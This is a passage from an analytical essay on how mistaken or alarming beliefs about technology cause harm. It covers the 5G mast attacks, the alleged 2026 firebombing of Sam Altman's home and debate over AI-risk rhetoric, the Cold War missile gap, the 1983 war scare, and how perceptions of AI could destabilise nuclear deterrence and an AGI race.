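Jolley and Paterson surveyed people only once, so their results can't show whether the theory made people angry or whether people who were already angry adopted it because they wanted someone to blame. They also found that a general tendency to believe in conspiracies was associated with approval of violence in general, so some of these people might have found another target if they had never heard of 5G. Approving of an attack in a survey is also very different from carrying one out.

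Even so, a wave of attacks on phone masts is hard to explain without the belief about them. The harm was much smaller than in the Post Office case, partly because the believers had less power. They had to act on their own and could go to prison for it, while the Post Office could use the courts against the people it suspected.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who worked part-time in a pizzeria and attended a community college.

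According to court filings, the man charged in the attack on Sam Altman's home had written that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that a document attributed to him also threatened Altman and executives at other AI companies. In it, he allegedly wrote that he had to set an example because he was urging others to kill.

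California prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered firearm and damage to property with explosives. In May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). On 8 July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now being treated.

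The FBI calls the attack planned and targeted, which is consistent with the defence's account because people with psychosis can make plans. But psychosis would make it harder to say what the belief about AI contributed. Without that belief, he might have done nothing or become fixated on something else.

If the allegations are correct, the attack depended on at least two beliefs. One was that AI would probably wipe out humanity, which is disputed. The other was that killing executives would help prevent this. There is little reason to believe that, because OpenAI would have appointed another chief executive and its competitors would have carried on. Someone could therefore share Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger, or a much higher one, and still see that the attack could only do harm.

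### Do the warnings share the blame?

*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley quickly accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, makes the fullest case for this, arguing that people who think the world is about to end may accept greater risks to stop it and may feel that ordinary morality no longer applies. Abrams points to the Islamic State, which used prophecies of the last days to justify its brutality, and to Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who sent bombs for nearly 20 years because he thought modern technology would be a disaster for humanity.

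The reasoning is plausible, because someone who believed that a few executives were about to kill eight billion people could start to find the usual objections to violence weak. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama also told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. But Abrams treats this belief as the cause of the attack even though no court has decided what happened or how Moreno-Gama's illness affected him.

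Another of Abrams's examples, the Zizians, fits less well because the killings don't seem to have been a way to slow down AI. The Zizians were a small group whose leader came to see AI as a threat. The authorities have linked the group to six deaths, including those of a landlord, a border patrol agent and a couple in Pennsylvania.

Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone. An apocalyptic belief can help explain a particular attack, but it takes much more than the belief to make someone violent.

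The organisations that warn about AI reject violence. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said after the attack that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". His lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures.

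These statements are evidence against the idea that the groups wanted this to happen. The warnings may still have affected him, since a person can believe a group's warning and ignore its advice about what to do.

We can't judge how dangerous the warnings are from a handful of cases. In the survey of American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, which implies that more than 40 million people hold the belief. If one in a million of them became violent, there would be over 40 attackers. That would be a serious problem for the police and for anyone who works at an AI company, even though the other believers had harmed nobody. To estimate the real proportion, researchers would need to count threats and attacks over several years and compare periods with more and fewer warnings. They could start with the surge of warnings in September 2026.

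Even a reliable estimate would not show whether the warnings are true. Abrams wants discussion of AI to rest on facts rather than fear, but if the facts are frightening, an honest account will frighten people. Altman seems to accept this. In a blog post after the attack, quoted in SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), he wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", but also that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He asked people to tone down their rhetoric while the debate continued.

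People can do that without hiding what they believe. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can give that figure, explain the reasoning and say that attacking people would not reduce that risk. Calling an executive a murderer adds no evidence for the estimate and gives an unstable listener someone to blame.

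## Governments that misjudge a rival's technology: archives and strategic analysis

A government that acts on a mistaken belief can do far more damage than a lone attacker, because it controls armies and perhaps nuclear weapons. Decades later, archives sometimes show what officials believed about a rival and what the rival had. The archives are never complete, because states keep some files secret, and officials write some of the others to defend their own decisions.

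### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first two satellites that autumn. American intelligence concluded that the missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme. A CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to this estimate and to a huge lack of information, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs remedied only in late 1961.

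Until then, analysts had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. The estimate for 1959 projected 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. In April 1960 a group of intelligence officers reported that they could find only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. But John F. Kennedy ran for president that year on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

The correction came on 21 September 1961, in the estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The last row of the table comes from a later estimate. The State Department has since published both.

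| Estimate | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 estimate | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
| September 1961 estimate | Mid-1963 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | Mid-1963 | About 250 |
| Later estimate | October 1963 | 105–120 |

The Soviet Union had built so few ICBMs because its first model was too bulky to deploy widely, and it was waiting for a smaller one. Analysts had been right that it could build a working missile, but wrong about how many it would deploy. They had also been roughly right about its shorter-range missiles, which had 250 to 300 launchers, mostly within range of Europe.

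The head of Air Force intelligence rejected the new figure. One of his four reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy, he thought, indicated a substantial ICBM force. But a government short of missiles also has a reason to act boldly, to hide the shortage. According to the 1961 estimate, Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". By encouraging its rival's false belief, the Soviet Union helped provoke an arms build-up against itself.

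By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs, and another 656 missiles on 41 submarines. The false belief explains only part of this buildup. Work on the first American ICBM and on the submarine missiles had begun before the Soviet test. According to Military Wiki, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was saying by February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. Kennedy still asked Congress for ten more missile submarines the following month, and the government went on adding ICBMs for years after the September estimate.

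The United States had reasons to build missiles besides the supposed gap with the Soviet Union. The Air Force and the Navy each wanted their own, Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence, and a larger force was more likely to survive an attack. In their 1961 estimate, US intelligence agencies also concluded that Soviet leaders eventually wanted several hundred launchers. The belief in a gap probably made the build-up faster and easier to win support for, but nobody knows how many fewer missiles the United States would have built without it.

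The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, argues that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It puts more weight on the impression that Soviet missiles and space flights made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency was defending its own record, but it was at least partly right, because the satellites alarmed many people who never saw a secret estimate.

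The false belief may have led to danger as well as extra spending. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly put medium-range missiles in Cuba, within range of American cities, and the two countries came near to nuclear war. Historians often give the Soviet shortage of ICBMs as one motive. If the American build-up made that shortage feel more urgent, the false belief contributed to the crisis, though Soviet leaders also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion.

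### The war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, warned of a real risk of war in a secret speech later published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington. The KGB's RYaN programme, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", looked for signs that the West was preparing to strike.

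This effort included a computer model. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, now at the National Archives, the model was supposed to measure the balance of strength between the two sides and signal when the Soviet Union had become so much weaker that striking first might be justified. It could have produced a warning even if nobody in the West was planning an attack. An error in its data would also have been hard to spot, because the result would have looked like an objective calculation.

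In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The historian Simon Miles recounts in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) that the imaginary war began in Yemen and spread to Finland and Norway. Soviet officers had to consider that such an exercise would be good cover for a real attack.

The 1990 review, by a board that advised the president on intelligence, took the danger seriously. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists the Soviet measures that the review described: moving nuclear weapons out of storage to forward positions, suspending air traffic, raising the readiness of forces and flying an unusually large number of reconnaissance missions. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes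 the board's conclusion that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), reporting that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time of Able Archer and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched the exercise calmly. If so, the computer model can't have brought the world close to war that November.

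The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Moving weapons out of storage is a sensible precaution for a government that thinks an attack is unlikely but possible, and the heightened readiness ended when the exercise did. The Soviet documents show that some senior people feared a first strike "to varying degrees", but that fear does not mean they were about to launch one. Miles's evidence is stronger on how close the Soviet Union came to attacking, while the review gives good reason to think Americans had not understood how their exercise looked from Moscow.

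The Soviet alert could still have become dangerous if the United States had responded to it. According to The Conversation, the American general Leonard Perroots learned of it and chose not to react. If he had raised the readiness of American forces, Soviet officers would have had better grounds for their fear.

Soviet leaders were mistaken mainly about what NATO intended, rather than about what its weapons could do. AI could lead to mistakes about both.

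### Submarines that only seem visible

A country has *second-strike capability* if it could suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still retaliate hard enough to make the attacker regret it. Missiles on submarines and lorries provide this capability because they are hard to find, but an AI system that combined data from thousands of sensors might find them.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) draws on three workshops that the RAND Corporation held with AI researchers and nuclear experts. It concludes that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends "as much or more on adversaries' perceptions" as on what AI can actually do. A tracking system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works, because it might reveal a rival's missiles for only a few minutes at a time and tempt its owner to attack before losing track of them again.

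A government that wrongly thinks its submarines can be found may be tempted to strike first, and the mistake could also lead to accidental war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country keeps two missile submarines at sea. Its navy thinks a surprise attack would have a 2% chance of sinking each one, so the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The government then hears that a rival's AI can track submarines and wrongly raises the 2% to 90%, which puts the chance of losing both at 81%. With a third submarine at sea, the chance of losing all three would still be 73%.

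The submarines are as safe as ever, but the government no longer trusts them. If it has years to respond, it can hide other missiles on land, which costs money but doesn't necessarily make war more likely. If it is in a hurry, it may decide to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors indicate an attack.

That would make a false alarm much more dangerous. While the government trusted its submarines, it could wait to see whether a reported attack was real, because the submarines could retaliate the next day. Without that trust, it has perhaps ten minutes to decide. If its sensors give a serious false alarm once every ten years, and its leaders would fire in response to one in twenty of these, the risk of an accidental nuclear war is one in 200 each year, or nearly 10% over twenty years.

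False alarms of this kind have occurred. In September 1983, weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction.

The rival in the example could end the danger by proving that its AI can't find submarines. But the proof might reveal how the rival hunts for them. The rival may also want to be feared, since, as Geist and Lohn point out, a country can win concessions with a capability that others only think it has. The Soviet Union tried something similar with its ICBMs.

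Some governments have already responded to such fears. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders worried that an American strike would kill them before they could give orders. They reportedly considered a system that would launch missiles automatically, then chose one that would pass launch authority to officers in the field. In 2015 Russia revealed plans for a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could evade American defences. Geist and Lohn take the plans as a sign that Russian leaders doubted their other weapons would survive an attack or get past those defences. The drone then alarmed Western observers.

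The false belief in the example would be hard to make true. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains that small underwater drones have little power and that communicating through seawater is difficult. Even at narrow passages that submarines must use, a navy would need an enormous number of sensors. Better AI would help interpret the data but would not give the drones more power.

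An attacker that can track a weapon must also be able to destroy it. Geist and Lohn describe a calculation for missile launchers that move by road. Even if an attacker knew exactly where a launcher was, the launcher could drive away while the attacking missile was in flight. Covering every place a single launcher might reach in ten minutes would take three 475-kiloton warheads. An attacker firing from nearby would need only one or two nuclear cruise missiles, but the other side would probably notice them on its borders. A worried government could therefore look for such missiles before concluding that its own were about to be destroyed.

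### Trusting a system too early or too late

Governments can also misjudge their own technology. Horowitz describes three stages in how people come to trust a new system. First they expect too much of it, and may stop checking its answers. After some failures they trust it too little, even though it keeps improving. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

In the first stage, a future Petrov might believe the machine. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people monitored a task with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They did worse than people who had no aid, because they missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable information contradicted it. Another problem is that designers would have to train an early-warning AI on simulated attacks, since there have been no real nuclear missile attacks.

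Too little trust in a technology can also be dangerous. In the American Civil War, Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles after faster-loading ones had become dependable, which probably hurt their army. If an AI could recognise a false alarm faster than people can, officers who ignored it would lose minutes they needed.

Horowitz says his model is notional and that there is too little evidence to test it on nuclear weapons. Not every technology goes through all three stages. DVD players, for example, improved steadily, and people's expectations rose with them.

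He also argues that countries will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate. If he is right, the government in the submarine example, having misjudged its rival's technology, would be more likely to overestimate its own and put an AI in charge of early warning before the AI was ready.

### The race to AGI

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Its contributors disagree about how powerful AGI will be and when it will arrive, but several think leaders' beliefs about it could start a conflict.

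In his paper, Karl Mueller examines the possibility that a country attacks a rival's AI programme to stop it from reaching AGI first. The attack might be a missile strike on a data centre or untraceable sabotage. Leaders would have to believe that the rival was getting close to AGI and that reaching it first would bring a large and lasting advantage for an attack to seem worthwhile. Either belief could be false. Mueller compares their position to Japan's in 1941, when strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war.

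Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, fears that such an attack could come quickly. During the Cold War, the two sides had years to develop rules and build contacts, whereas AI might change the balance of power within months. He therefore wants common safety standards and ways to verify that countries follow them. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when nobody knows how far their rivals have got. She would shorten that period by moving faster, as long as governments can observe one another's progress.

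The missile gap supports Kreps on openness but not on speed. Fear of Soviet ICBMs grew while Americans couldn't see them, and it took four years for better intelligence to correct the estimates. If AI's abilities changed greatly every few months, a government might still be checking one claim when the next was made.

AI is also harder to inspect than a missile base. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, and Brundage thinks governments could keep track of most advanced chips. But a photograph doesn't show what a model can do or whether its makers have found a better way to train it.

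Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military power of AGI, particularly if its rival is already nervous. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because companies attract investors by making large claims. People who warn that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world may persuade governments to slow down together, but they may also persuade one of them to race or attack. A warning that AGI would be uncontrollable gives a government less reason to want to build it first.

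### Why governments might hold back

The political scientist James Fearon makes the strongest case in the collection that these fears are exaggerated. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country escape nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, lorries and bombers almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city.

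The defender would also have time to respond by using decoys, moving its weapons at random or disconnecting their controls from outside networks. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes if AI made the oceans transparent. A much richer or more advanced country would still be unable to invade safely. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but the United States has failed to stop it from developing nuclear weapons.

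This argument is mostly about what AGI could really do, and a frightened leader might not accept it. Fearon thinks even a leader who believed an attack was more likely to succeed would probably not plan one, because the strike could not be tested and the gains would seldom justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike, which he does not rule out.

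Militaries have their own reasons to be careful. They test equipment before relying on it, and commanders dislike giving up control of their most powerful weapons. Horowitz notes that in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. A person could still act on a machine's bad advice, but would also be able to doubt it, as Petrov did.

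A country losing the race wouldn't necessarily want to attack, either. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and put them to better use. The American AI industry is also spread across so many companies and sites that crippling it would take a large, obvious attack, which could bring a devastating response. A small act of sabotage would be easier to deny but would delay the industry less.

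In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply a Cold War remedy to AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival has less reason to try one. This would help even if the rival wrongly believed that AGI was close, because an attack would still look unlikely to prevent AGI. The nuclear equivalent is to have several kinds of weapons that are hard to find in different ways, so that a false rumour about submarines doesn't make a government think it has lost its whole deterrent.
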